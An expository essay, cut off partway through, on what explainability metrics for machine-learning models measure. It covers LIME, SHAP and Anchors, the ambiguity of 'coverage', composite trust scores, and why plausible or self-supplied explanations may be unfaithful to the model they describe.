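# What explainability metrics measure, and whether explanation coverage indicates trustworthiness

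## Models, explanations and what it means to measure them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It mainly produces methods that give reasons for a system's outputs, such as the words that led a filter to mark an email as spam, or the entries in a credit file that led a bank's software to turn down a loan. Explainability metrics score how well these methods do this. Researchers use the scores to compare methods, companies use them to show regulators that they have complied with a rule, and both use them to argue that a system deserves trust. The inference from a score to trustworthiness is only as strong as the link between what the score measures and what people wanted to know about the system.

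### Models and explainers

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input, such as the text of an email or a row of figures about a borrower, and returns an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's internal numbers (its parameters), adjusting them until the outputs fit past examples. Practitioners call the output a prediction even when it concerns the present, as in "this email is spam". Often the model produces only a score, such as a probability, and the surrounding software turns it into a decision by comparing it with a threshold.

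Some models, such as a short list of if-then rules, are simple enough that a person can read them and follow how they get from input to output. These models are interpretable by design. An engineer can print out all of the millions of parameters in a neural network and still have no idea why it refused a loan, so researchers build explainers for such models. An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and one or more of its outputs and returns an explanation. The explanation is post hoc if the explainer is a separate procedure that someone applies to an already trained model.

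An explanation is local if it concerns a single output (why did this applicant get this score?) and global if it concerns the model's behaviour as a whole (which factors generally raise the score?). The most studied form is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. A feature can be a column in a table, a word or a patch of pixels. The number is usually positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

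Two feature-attribution methods come up often. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model that mimics the original model near that input, and reports the simple model's weights as the attributions.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the input features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Each feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already included, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.

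Both methods return a list of numbers even when the list describes the model poorly. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a position paper on the state of explainability metrics, points out that post-hoc methods rely on approximations and that a slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

*Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) retells an example of why explanations are useful, taken from the paper that introduced LIME. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that some of its predictions rested on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic but happened to be common in one of the two groups. Such a classifier will probably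 do worse on messages that lack those words, a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal.

The example also shows that accuracy on one set of test data does not establish that a system is reliable. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task correctly under the conditions of its use, which may differ from those of the test.

Trust is a person's attitude, a willingness to depend on the system, and people can have it or lack it for many reasons. Cho and colleagues take their definition of trustworthiness from *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* by Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021). Under this definition, a system is trustworthy to a stakeholder in a context if it works properly in that context and the stakeholder is justified in believing so, given that they do believe it.

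Whether a system "works properly" is a fact about the system. Reliability is a large part of working properly, though a lender might reasonably want it to include fairness too. Whether a belief is "justified" depends on the believer's evidence. An engineer who has seen the test logs may have good grounds to believe that the system works properly, while a loan applicant who sees it only from outside has to take that on faith, so the same system can be trustworthy to the engineer and not to the applicant. The phrase "given that they do believe it" means that a system can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it.

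People may therefore depend on an untrustworthy system or avoid a trustworthy one, as Kästner and colleagues stress. Engineers and social scientists also study trust and trustworthiness separately. Hoppe (2024), in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, describes passengers' trust as resting on their own assessment of a vehicle's abilities, benevolence and integrity, and technical trustworthiness as a sum of measurable parameters, often drawn from standards. A passenger survey and a braking test could both give excellent results, but neither result could replace the other.

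Explanations bear mainly on the "justified" part of the definition. Like test results or a long track record, they can give a person grounds for thinking that the system works properly. An inaccurate explanation gives no such grounds, even if it is reassuring. This point seems to be missing from much of the literature. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics principles, found a general assumption that explainability will "build trust" and only rare discussion of whether the explanations are accurate or reliable.

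### From a concept to a number

Explainability has no natural unit, so people have to construct each metric. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, borrow a scheme for this from measurement theory in the social sciences. It starts with a concept, the property that people care about. A specification then makes the concept precise for a particular setting. The final step is an indicator, which in practice means a formula and the number it yields on actual data. A metric is valid if it measures the property it is said to measure, and it can fail to do so because of a problem at any of these steps.

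Cho and colleagues provide a good worked example because they set out every step and then reported a failure. Their concept is the trustworthiness of a text classifier's prediction, in the sense of Kästner and colleagues. Their specification is that a correct prediction is trustworthy if its explanation is plausible, meaning convincing to a person. Their formula uses LIME to find the words that mattered most for the prediction, then uses word embeddings to compute how closely each word is related in meaning to the name of the predicted class. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. In the newsgroup example, "Post" has a similarity of 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism" in one embedding model. Both values are very low, which suggests a problem. The final number is the percentage of a classifier's predictions that pass.

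The step from concept to specification can go wrong because plausibility differs from faithfulness, which is the extent to which an explanation accurately represents how the model behaves or computes. Cho and colleagues assume that LIME's explanations are faithful. If one is not, it may list sensible-looking words even though the classifier relies on "Posting" and "Host". A strange explanation may also come from either a bad model or a bad explainer, and a person looking at it usually cannot tell which.

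A formula may also fail to capture the specification it is based on. Cho and colleagues calibrated their cut-offs for what counts as "related" on 32,000 pairs of synonyms and 32,000 random pairs of words. But a word can be excellent evidence for a topic without being close to a synonym of it. For example, "Sunday" might be a good clue that a message is about Christianity.

A metric's score also depends on settings such as how many words to keep from each explanation. Seth and Sankarapu warn that evaluators can adjust these settings until they get the result they want, and that little effort goes into choosing them in a principled way.

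Cho and colleagues tuned the metric on around 1,600 models, many trained on deliberately corrupted data, and found a version whose score fell as the corruption increased. They then tested that version on 328 explanations that people had labelled as trustworthy or not, and it performed poorly. They suspect that artificial corruption is a bad proxy for the faults of real classifiers. They may well be right, but even a perfect match with the human labels would have shown only that the metric reproduces people's judgements of explanations, and the definition also requires the system to work properly.

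Researchers mostly cannot check an explainability metric against explanations known to be correct. Seth and Sankarapu identify this lack of ground truth as a central difficulty. If researchers already knew the correct explanation of a network's output, they would hardly need the explainer. They instead score properties that a good explanation should have, and hope that together these properties indicate a correct one.

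Shanklin and colleagues add that metrics can disagree without any measurement error. The statement "these three features explain the decision" could mean that the decision would change without the three features, or that the three alone would be enough to produce it. One of these claims can be true while the other is false, so two metrics that test them may rank the same explanations in opposite orders. More data or a better estimate will not settle such a disagreement, and somebody has to decide which claim matters for the use at hand.

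### How many quantities go by the name of explainability

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) compiled the most thorough inventory of these metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of the literature up to January 2025. They read 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that proposed a new metric or a new variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, but many were near-duplicates, and merging them left 41 groups. The review excluded studies that ask people about explanations, so the full range of quantities is larger.

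The 41 groups serve seven different aims:

- parsimony: the explanation is short;
- plausibility: it agrees with what people expect;
- coverage: there is an explanation for every output;
- fidelity: it reflects the model's true reasoning (another word for faithfulness);
- continuity: similar cases get similar explanations;
- consistency: running the explainer again gives the same result;
- efficiency: the explanation is cheap to compute.

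Fidelity is the direct target of 18 groups, and plausibility follows with 12. Coverage and consistency have two groups each, and efficiency has one. Hearing only that a system "scores highly on explainability" therefore tells you very little, since its explanations might be accurate or just brief. Thirteen of the groups score an explanation without using the model at all, and most of these give higher scores to explanations that are concise or look sensible.

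None of the seven aims concerns whether the model's predictions are correct. Dembinsky and colleagues do suggest measuring predictive performance instead of fidelity when people can read the model directly, since there is then no separate explanation to compare with it. Any other model could be wrong most of the time and still have explanations that do well on every aim, though plausibility might suffer.

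The group with the most papers (119) compares explanations with a reference answer. Researchers sometimes construct the data so that they know the answer in advance, but often they ask people to mark the parts of the input that ought to matter. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that comparing explanations with these marks tends to measure plausibility more than fidelity. For example, an explanation of the newsgroup classifier that listed "Posting" and "Host" would score very badly against a human annotator's marks because it accurately described a bad model.

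It is also unclear how to interpret a score. Few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good, and Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing with a naive or random explanation to get at least some sense of scale. Scores are less informative when a method uses the same metric to generate its explanations. For example, some methods for producing counterfactuals (small changes to an input that would change the output) search directly for changes that are plausible and close to the original input, so a high plausibility score is expected.

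### A credit model to test them on

In the United States, a creditor that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. Shanklin and colleagues use an example of such a refusal that is small enough to work through by hand.

The model estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will default, and the creditor refuses anyone whose probability is above a threshold. It is easier to work with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of one half, higher values mean a likelier default, and contributions on this scale simply add up. Four factors matter:

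| Factor | Denied applicant | Approved reference applicant | Effect on the log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | yes | no | +4 if card utilisation is also high, otherwise 0 |
| High card utilisation (much of the card limit in use) | yes | no | the same +4, only if the history is also short |
| Past delinquency (missed payments) | yes | no | +3 |
| Many credit inquiries (checks by lenders) | yes | no | +2.5 |

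Write *h*, *u*, *d* and *q* for the four factors, in the order of the table, each equal to 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The model is then

log-odds = base + 4·*h*·*u* + 3·*d* + 2.5·*q*

where the base is the score of the reference applicant, who has none of the four. The denied applicant has them all, so the gap between the two is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. This gap is what an explanation of the refusal has to account for. It is a big one. If the base were −6, say, the reference applicant's probability of default would be about 0.25% and the denied applicant's about 97%.

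The question "Why was the score so high?" can't be answered without a reference applicant to compare against. A different reference could change both the gap between the scores and the factors that account for it.

Anyone can compute this model's score for all 16 combinations of the four factors, so we know exactly how it behaves. Nobody can write out a real network's whole function like this. The formula doesn't show whether people with many inquiries actually default more often. It also doesn't determine how a list with one number per factor should report the 4, because the 3 belongs to the delinquency and the 2.5 to the inquiries, but the 4 applies only when a short history and high utilisation occur together.

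## What explanation coverage counts

Of the seven aims that metrics serve, coverage sounds like the easiest to check, since it only asks for an explanation for every output. However, both of the metric groups that Dembinsky and colleagues found for coverage score the explanation without consulting the model, so neither can detect an explanation that is wrong about the model. The word "coverage" is also ambiguous, because people use it for at least five different fractions:

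| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rate | decisions delivered with some explanation | all decisions |
| Input coverage | inputs for which the explainer returns an explanation that passes a stated test of validity | all inputs tested |
| Output coverage | classes that appear in the explanation | all classes the model can predict |
| Rule coverage | inputs to which a rule applies | all inputs in a reference set |
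| Process coverage | steps from input to output that an explanation describes | all steps from input to output |

A company that reports "90% coverage" without naming the fraction could mean any of these.

### Decisions, inputs and classes

Calculating the explanation rate requires only a log of decisions. If a lender refused 10,000 applicants last year and sent reasons to 9,700 of them, its rate for refusals is 97%. A US lender would want to know this because it must also give reasons to the other 300.

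The coverage rate is much less useful when an explainer always returns something, as LIME and SHAP do. A lender that attaches SHAP to its model has 100% coverage from the first day. Coverage would stay at 100% if the lender switched to a worse model or if a bug made all the attributions random, so the rate can't be used to detect either problem. An explainer that returned nothing when it had no accurate explanation would even score lower than one that returned random numbers.

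Input coverage counts only explanations that pass a validity test. An online version of the review, hosted by Dembinsky's research centre, DFKI, leaves the choice of test open because it depends on the kind of explanation. A LIME explanation can count as valid if enough of the altered copies of the input belong to the target class or the opposite one. If nearly all the copies get the same output, LIME's simple model has almost nothing to learn from. A set of rules covers an input if at least one rule applies to it. For explanations that consist of example cases, at least one example must lie within a set distance of the input.

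The test for LIME checks whether the explainer had enough data to work with, while the test for rules checks whether any rule applies to the input, so 94% coverage on one is not comparable to 94% on the other. Whoever sets the cut-off can also change the result considerably. Doubling the allowed distance makes more inputs "close enough" to an example and raises the coverage, even though the examples haven't changed.

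DFKI's *Output Coverage* defines output coverage as the fraction of target classes that appear in the explanation, for instance because at least one rule predicts them. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, later or never, a list of rules that only ever predicts "later" or "never" has an output coverage of two thirds. This is worth checking because the hospital may well care most about the missing class. But a single rule is enough for a class to count, so three very narrow rules could reach 100% while applying to hardly any patients.

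### Steps between input and output

Every decision can have an explanation that leaves out most of what happened between the input and the output. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "predictive process coverage" for the part of this process that an explanation describes. The researchers reviewed 50 papers on explaining language-processing systems and found that many approaches explain only part of the process and leave the user to work out the rest.

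Danilevsky and colleagues illustrate coverage with two systems that solve mathematical word problems. One explains its answer by showing the sequence of operations that led to it. This covers the arithmetic, but not how the system got from the text of the problem to those operations. The other system covers more because it adds text describing the thinking behind each formula. They compare an incomplete explanation to a maths exam answer that leaves out a critical step, which usually loses marks.

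They give no formula for process coverage. The obvious one is the number of steps described divided by the number of steps taken, but the result depends on how you split the process into steps. Suppose a problem takes three operations: multiply 3 by 12, subtract 6, and halve the result. An explanation lists all three but doesn't mention how the system read the problem. Process coverage is 1/2 if reading and arithmetic count as one step each, and 3/4 if each operation counts as a separate step. Researchers who report what fraction of a neural network they have explained have to make a similar choice of unit.

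Coverage also depends on the kind of explanation. Danilevsky and colleagues note that explanations that show a derivation tend to cover more of the process, while those that point to similar past cases may cover little or none of it. They also think that the right amount of coverage depends on the audience, and that the bare operations might be enough for a technical user. I would add that the description of a step also has to be correct. Text about the reasoning behind a formula meaningfully increases process coverage only if the system actually arrived at the formula that way.

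### How Anchors finds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give the most exact definition of rule coverage in *Anchors*. They built the Anchors explainer to solve what they call the "unclear coverage" of LIME, their earlier explainer. LIME reports weights that hold near one input, but not how far "near" extends. A user who sees that "not" counted in favour of a positive verdict on "This movie is not bad" may expect "not" to do the same in other sentences, where it often does the opposite.

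Anchors returns an if-then rule instead. For this sentence, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model will almost certainly predict "positive". If either word is missing, the rule does not apply, and the user knows it offers no guidance.

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the input whose output needs explaining, *A* for a rule that is true of *x*, and *z* for a random sample from some reference distribution. For tables of data, *z* comes from the rows of a dataset. For text, it is an altered copy of the sentence. Then

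precision(*A*) = probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *A* applies to *z*

coverage(*A*) = probability that *A* applies to *z*

The user sets a minimum precision, usually 0.95. Among the rules that reach it, Anchors looks for the one with the largest coverage. There are far too many possible rules to try them all, so the search builds one up:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everything.
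2. Make a list of candidates, each of which adds one condition that is true of *x*.
3. Draw samples that satisfy each candidate, run the model on them, and estimate the candidate's precision. The procedure spends most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest precision. If it reaches the minimum with high probability, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

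A fuller version of the search keeps several candidates at each round and returns the widest rule that passes.

The credit model from the previous section is small enough to do this exactly. Let the base be −6, and suppose that the creditor refuses anyone whose probability of default is above one half, which means log-odds above 0. The contributions then have to add up to more than 6. Only applicants with a short history, high utilisation and at least one of the other two factors get there, which is 3 of the 16 combinations. If we treat all 16 as equally common, the search for the denied applicant goes like this:

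| Rule | Combinations it applies to | Refusals among them | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 16 | 3 | 100% | 0.19 |
| short history | 8 | 3 | 50% | 0.38 |
| short history and high utilisation | 4 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| short history, high utilisation and past delinquency | 2 | 2 | 12.5% | 1.00 |
| all four factors | 1 | 1 | 6.25% | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the first to reach 0.95, so the search stops there. The fourth condition in the last row halves the number of combinations covered without changing the precision.

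A rule that used many inquiries instead of past delinquency would have had exactly the same coverage and precision, so Anchors has no basis for choosing between them. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that when several rules meet the criteria, the official software picks one at random. Chance could therefore determine whether the applicant is told about missed payments or credit checks, although both rules are true of the model.

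The 12.5% also depends on all combinations being equally common. If only 3% of real applicants had these three factors together, the same rule would cover only 3% of real applicants. A coverage figure therefore needs a description of the reference set as well as the rule.

For text, the default software looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, rather than maximising coverage. Lopardo and colleagues explain that computing coverage can take a lot of computation, and is impossible without a collection of texts to compute it on. Shorter rules tend to have higher coverage. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes minimising length and maximising coverage as equivalent under the way Anchors samples text. The software alters each word independently with the same probability, so the chance that a sample still contains all the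 words in a rule depends only on how many words the rule has.

The equivalence between short rules and high coverage holds for altered copies of one sentence but not for real texts. A rule that requires "great" and one that requires "sublime" are equally short, but many more restaurant reviews contain "great". In one of Lopardo and colleagues' examples, Anchors returned the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" for a positive review, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. To interpret the 0.12, a reader needs to know whether it is a share of actual reviews or of altered copies of this one.

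### What a wider rule costs

Adding a condition to a rule never makes it apply to more inputs, and it usually makes the rule more precise. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes the search as a gradual move from a general explanation to a specific one, with coverage falling and precision rising each round. In the credit example, lowering the required precision from 0.95 to 0.7 would stop the search one row earlier. The rule would cover twice as many combinations and be wrong about a quarter of them.

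At the other extreme, a rule that lists every feature of the input has perfect precision, because it applies only to that input and exact copies of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, an early paper on Anchors, call such a rule trivial to find and useless. The Alan Turing Institute warns that Anchors may fail to find a suitable rule if the required precision is too strict or the model too complex. A lender could hide these failures by giving the full list of features as the rule, which would bring its explanation rate back to 100%.

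Other tools balance precision and coverage differently. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares Anchors, at its default minimum precision of 0.95, with a new method that has no minimum. For two types of model, the new method's rules mostly had a precision between 0.8 and 0.9, and Anchors' rules were usually more precise. For LightGBM, the more complex of the two, the new method had wider coverage on every dataset it could run on. Anchors' rules had relatively wide coverage for decision trees and random forests, which are simpler, but not for LightGBM. Low coverage may therefore be due as much to the model as to the explainer.

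The 2016 paper also contains the first comparison with LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model of 400 decision trees on each of two public datasets. The task in "adult" is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task in "hospital readmission" is to predict whether a patient will return within 30 days, later or never. They generated explanations for some cases, then measured on separate test data how often each explanation applied and how often it was right about the model's output.

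LIME has no stated coverage, so the researchers assumed that a LIME explanation applies to every case within a certain distance, and then varied that distance. Anchors' rules were more precise at every level of coverage. LIME did particularly badly on the hospital data, which has more features, and distances become less informative as features are added. The two widest Anchors rules together covered 65% of the adult data and 81% of the hospital data with high precision.

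This is decent evidence that rules generalise more safely than local weights, but the conditions favoured Anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that both models behave simply over much of their input space, and they added the distance rule to LIME themselves. No people took part either, which matters because the paper first defines coverage as how often people *think* they can predict what the model will do. A rule makes clear when it applies, so its measured coverage is probably close to coverage in this sense. But a simulation can't show where users would believe a LIME explanation applies.

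A precise rule with wide coverage can also describe a bad model. One system in the 2016 paper answers questions about pictures. For one picture, Anchors found that the system answers "banana" to about 95% of questions containing the word "What". The rule is short, precise and widely applicable because the system largely ignores the rest of the question. A more serious case, in the 2018 paper, is a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again. One rule for "re-arrested" includes the conditions "male" and "black", and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

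Precision here means agreement with the model, not with the facts. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) shows that the precision of an anchor is identical to one measure of faithfulness, local sufficiency, which is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same output. A high value means only that the explanation is faithful to the model. In the extreme case, a credit model that refuses everybody can be explained by a rule with no conditions, which has 100% precision and 100% coverage.

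Mullins (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, reaches a similar conclusion through geometry. He treats each input as a point in space and measures its coverage by the radius of the largest ball that contains the point and has the same output throughout. He proves that, leaving aside models with only one output and points exactly on the boundary, coverage is infinite everywhere only for a model that divides the space in two with a flat boundary. A ball of any size fits on either side of such a boundary. A flat boundary in the wrong place also has infinite coverage, and Mullins points out that explainability in this sense need not imply that the model learned correctly from its data.

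### Four percentages for the same thousand decisions

Suppose that a lender's model makes 1,000 decisions, and that an auditor checks the explanations in four ways. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Decisions that pass | "Coverage" |
|---|---|---|
| The decision carries a feature attribution | 1,000 | 100% |
| The attribution passes the explainer's validity test | 940 | 94% |
| The decision falls under a rule with a precision of 0.95 or more | 620 | 62% |
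| The attribution passes a faithfulness threshold | 500 | 50% |

The lender could truthfully advertise any of the four. It could also change the denominator. If all 500 faithful attributions are among the 940 valid ones, 53% of valid attributions are faithful, which sounds slightly better than 50% of decisions.

The figures can't be combined without more information either. There are only 1,000 decisions, so the 620 under a precise rule and the 500 with a faithful attribution must overlap by at least 120, and could overlap by as much as 500. The share with both is between 12% and 50%, and the auditor would have to check the individual cases to find the exact figure.

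The model's accuracy does not enter any of these percentages. All four tests look at the explanation, the model or both, and none of them uses the record of which borrowers actually repaid. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions turn out to be right, the coverage figures are 100, 94, 62 and 50%. If only 500 turn out to be right, they are still 100, 94, 62 and 50%. (DFKI mentions a variant of rule coverage that counts only rules associated with the correct class, which could bring accuracy in, but then the figure mixes two properties.)

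Knowing which decisions lack a good explanation would help the auditor more. These decisions are unlikely to be a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues note that rules for borderline predictions may have to be longer, and longer rules cover fewer cases. The model is probably also wrong most often about borderline applicants. If so, the 380 decisions outside the precise rules would contain more than their share of the mistakes, and an overall figure of 62% would not show this.

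### Coverage targets and trust scores

Figures like these appear in company policies. Hull's *How to Measure AI Impact Across Lifecycle Governance* lists targets for organisations that use AI to write code, including "SHAP values coverage" above 80% during development and an "explainability score" above 0.7 at deployment. The targets are recommendations from Hull's own company, Exceeds AI, which sells software for tracking such code.

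Hull defines neither. If "SHAP values coverage" is an explanation rate, any team that runs SHAP on every output will reach 100%. If it is the share of attributions that pass some test, the difficulty of reaching 80% depends on the test. The same team could meet the target under the first definition and miss it badly under the second.

Public bodies have mostly described what explanations should do and left others to define the metrics. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) lists four principles from a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A system should give evidence or reasons for all its outputs. Users should be able to understand the explanations. The explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. Finally, the system should operate only under the conditions for which it was designed, or when it is confident enough in its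 output. The explanation rate measures compliance with only the first principle.

NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models, but sets no minimum score. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, describes methods for meeting different stakeholders' explainability objectives. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, combines checks of an organisation's processes with technical tests, including one that shows which features contribute most to a model's outputs. An organisation that wants a coverage percentage still has to decide what to count.

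ComplAI itself goes the other way and reduces everything to one number. It is a software framework that scores a model on explainability, robustness, performance, fairness and resistance to changes in the data, each out of 100. The user gives each score a weight, and the weighted sum is the "AI Trust factor":

trust factor = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

where each *s* is a score and each *w* its weight.

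ComplAI's explainability score is based on counterfactuals. For every case in a validation set, ComplAI finds a very similar case that gets a different output and counts how many features differ between the two. Cases that need only one change get the highest weight, and the weight falls with each additional change, on the idea that an explanation with fewer changes is easier to understand. With invented weights of 1 for one change and 0.8 for two, a model for which 90% of cases need one change and 10% need two would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, or 98%.

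The robustness score measures how far apart the cases in these same pairs are. A small distance means a small change can alter the output, so the score is low. A model whose output flips after a slight change to a single feature therefore gets an excellent explainability score and a poor robustness score. This seems to happen often. In four of the six datasets in De and colleagues' main comparison, the model with the highest explainability score also had the lowest robustness score.

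One of these models predicts vehicle prices. It scored 99.43 for explainability, 47.25 for robustness, 92.48 for performance and 99 for resistance to changes in the data. With equal weights, its trust factor is

(99.43 + 47.25 + 92.48 + 99) / 4 = 84.54

which was the second highest of the four models tested on that task, although the other three all had robustness scores above 86. A simpler invented pair shows the effect in isolation. Models A and B both score 90 for performance and 90 for resistance to changes in the data, and differ in the other two scores:

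| Model | Explainability | Robustness | Trust factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 50 | (98 + 50 + 90 + 90) / 4 = 82 |
| B | 70 | 74 | (70 + 74 + 90 + 90) / 4 = 81 |

Model A scores higher even though it is much less robust, because its counterfactuals are shorter. An organisation could give robustness more weight, but any weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. ComplAI also lets an organisation set a minimum for each score and block any model that falls below one of them, which is a better safeguard.

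De and colleagues' case study supports looking at the parts separately. They trained a loan-approval model that reached an explainability score of 92.86% and an average robustness score of 98.35%. When they broke its results down by group, they found it performed very poorly for applicants without a credit history and was biased against women, especially unmarried women. They decided it could not be deployed.

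## Post-hoc explanations and faithful explanations

An organisation that wants accurate explanations, rather than just a high coverage figure, has to decide how to produce them. It can run a post-hoc explainer on a trained model, or it can use a model that supplies its own explanations. Neither choice settles whether the explanations are faithful. "Post hoc" describes how someone made an explanation, while "faithful" describes whether it is true of the model, and all four combinations occur:

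| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc | An Anchors rule that holds without exception for the credit model | "Predicted to be arrested because they are black", for a model that does not use race |
| Supplied by the model | A short rule list that is itself the model | A graph network that highlights irrelevant nodes |

The Anchors rule from the previous section (short history, high utilisation and past delinquency) is true of the credit model, even though a separate search found it.

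*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that uses only age and criminal history to predict whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a post-hoc explainer could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. That rule would misdescribe how the model makes its predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a secret risk score that US courts use, of depending on race. ProPublica had fitted its own linear model to the scores, and that model used race, but COMPAS itself may not.

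Rudin's example of a model that is interpretable by design is a list of three rules, which a program called CORELS learned from data. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences; or
- of any age, with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader who follows the list does exactly what the model does, so the list cannot be an inaccurate explanation of how the model makes its predictions.

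### A model that explains itself badly

The remaining cell of the table is the surprising one. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and a graph neural network is a network that takes graphs as input. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor picks out a small part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part alone. If *G* is the graph, *e* the extractor and *g* the classifier, the whole network is

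*f*(*G*) = *g*(*e*(*G*))

This looks like a guarantee of faithfulness, because the classifier never sees anything outside the explanation. But the extractor sees everything. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show what can go wrong with a task about coloured nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have nothing to do with the answer. A network can still get every graph right as follows:

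1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes.
2. It returns the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
3. The classifier answers "positive" if it receives violet and "negative" if it receives green.

The extractor determines the answer by itself and passes it on in code. A user who reads the explanation would conclude that the violet node made the graph positive. Swapping the two colours in steps 2 and 3 gives a second network with identical predictions and opposite explanations.

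Azzolin and colleagues prove that several popular designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way. They also trained three designs on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations, such as the punctuation in a film review or the background of a handwritten digit. The networks learned to give explanations close to the intended ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy.

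The results of ordinary training matter more than sabotage, which is a special case. One design, SMGNN, reached 98.9% accuracy on the coloured nodes, but a faithfulness test rejected 87% of its explanations. The test adds other parts of the graph back to the explanation and rejects it if the prediction changes. On the digits, SMGNN was 87% accurate but tended to highlight the background, and the test rejected over 99% of its explanations. Another design, GSAT, correctly highlighted the digit, and the test rejected about 2% of its explanations. On the film reviews, SMGNN did well and highlighted emotional words. GSAT returned the whole review as its explanation, which passed the test every time but gave the user no information about which words mattered.

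These failures are probably less common than they appear, partly because the researchers chose settings that favoured short explanations, which may push a network towards using a code. Their test can also reject a faithful explanation if the altered graph is unlike anything in the training data. Still, the same kind of network gave good explanations on one dataset and meaningless ones on another, and developers cannot control which they get.

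*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Its example is attention, a component of language models that gives each word a weight. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations until later studies cast doubt on them. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) reports limitations in both self-explaining graph networks and the metrics for testing them. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports that faithful explanations for these networks are intractable to find and can be prohibitively large. It proposes adding a second channel that works by readable rules.

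### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

People can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate text generator learns to justify a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Its output will sound human, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model reached its decision. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on a risk prediction and believes the reasons given for it.

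They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's output when punctuation is highlighted, and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasons. Better decisions by users therefore don't show that the explanations are faithful.

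The opposite case occurred in *GnnXemplar* (2025), which presents a method for explaining graph networks with written rules. One network had to classify users as active or inactive. In the data, inactive users are mainly connected to active ones, but the rule for the inactive class implied that they are connected to each other. The rule looked wrong but matched the network's behaviour well. The researchers checked the network's predictions and found that it also labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive. The network had learned a false pattern, and the rule described that pattern correctly. Only 68% of the users labelled inactive were actually inactive. A reviewer who rejected the rule as implausible would have discarded useful evidence of the network's errors.

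### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand, or if its owner keeps it secret. Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be equal to it, and nobody would need the black box.
2. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
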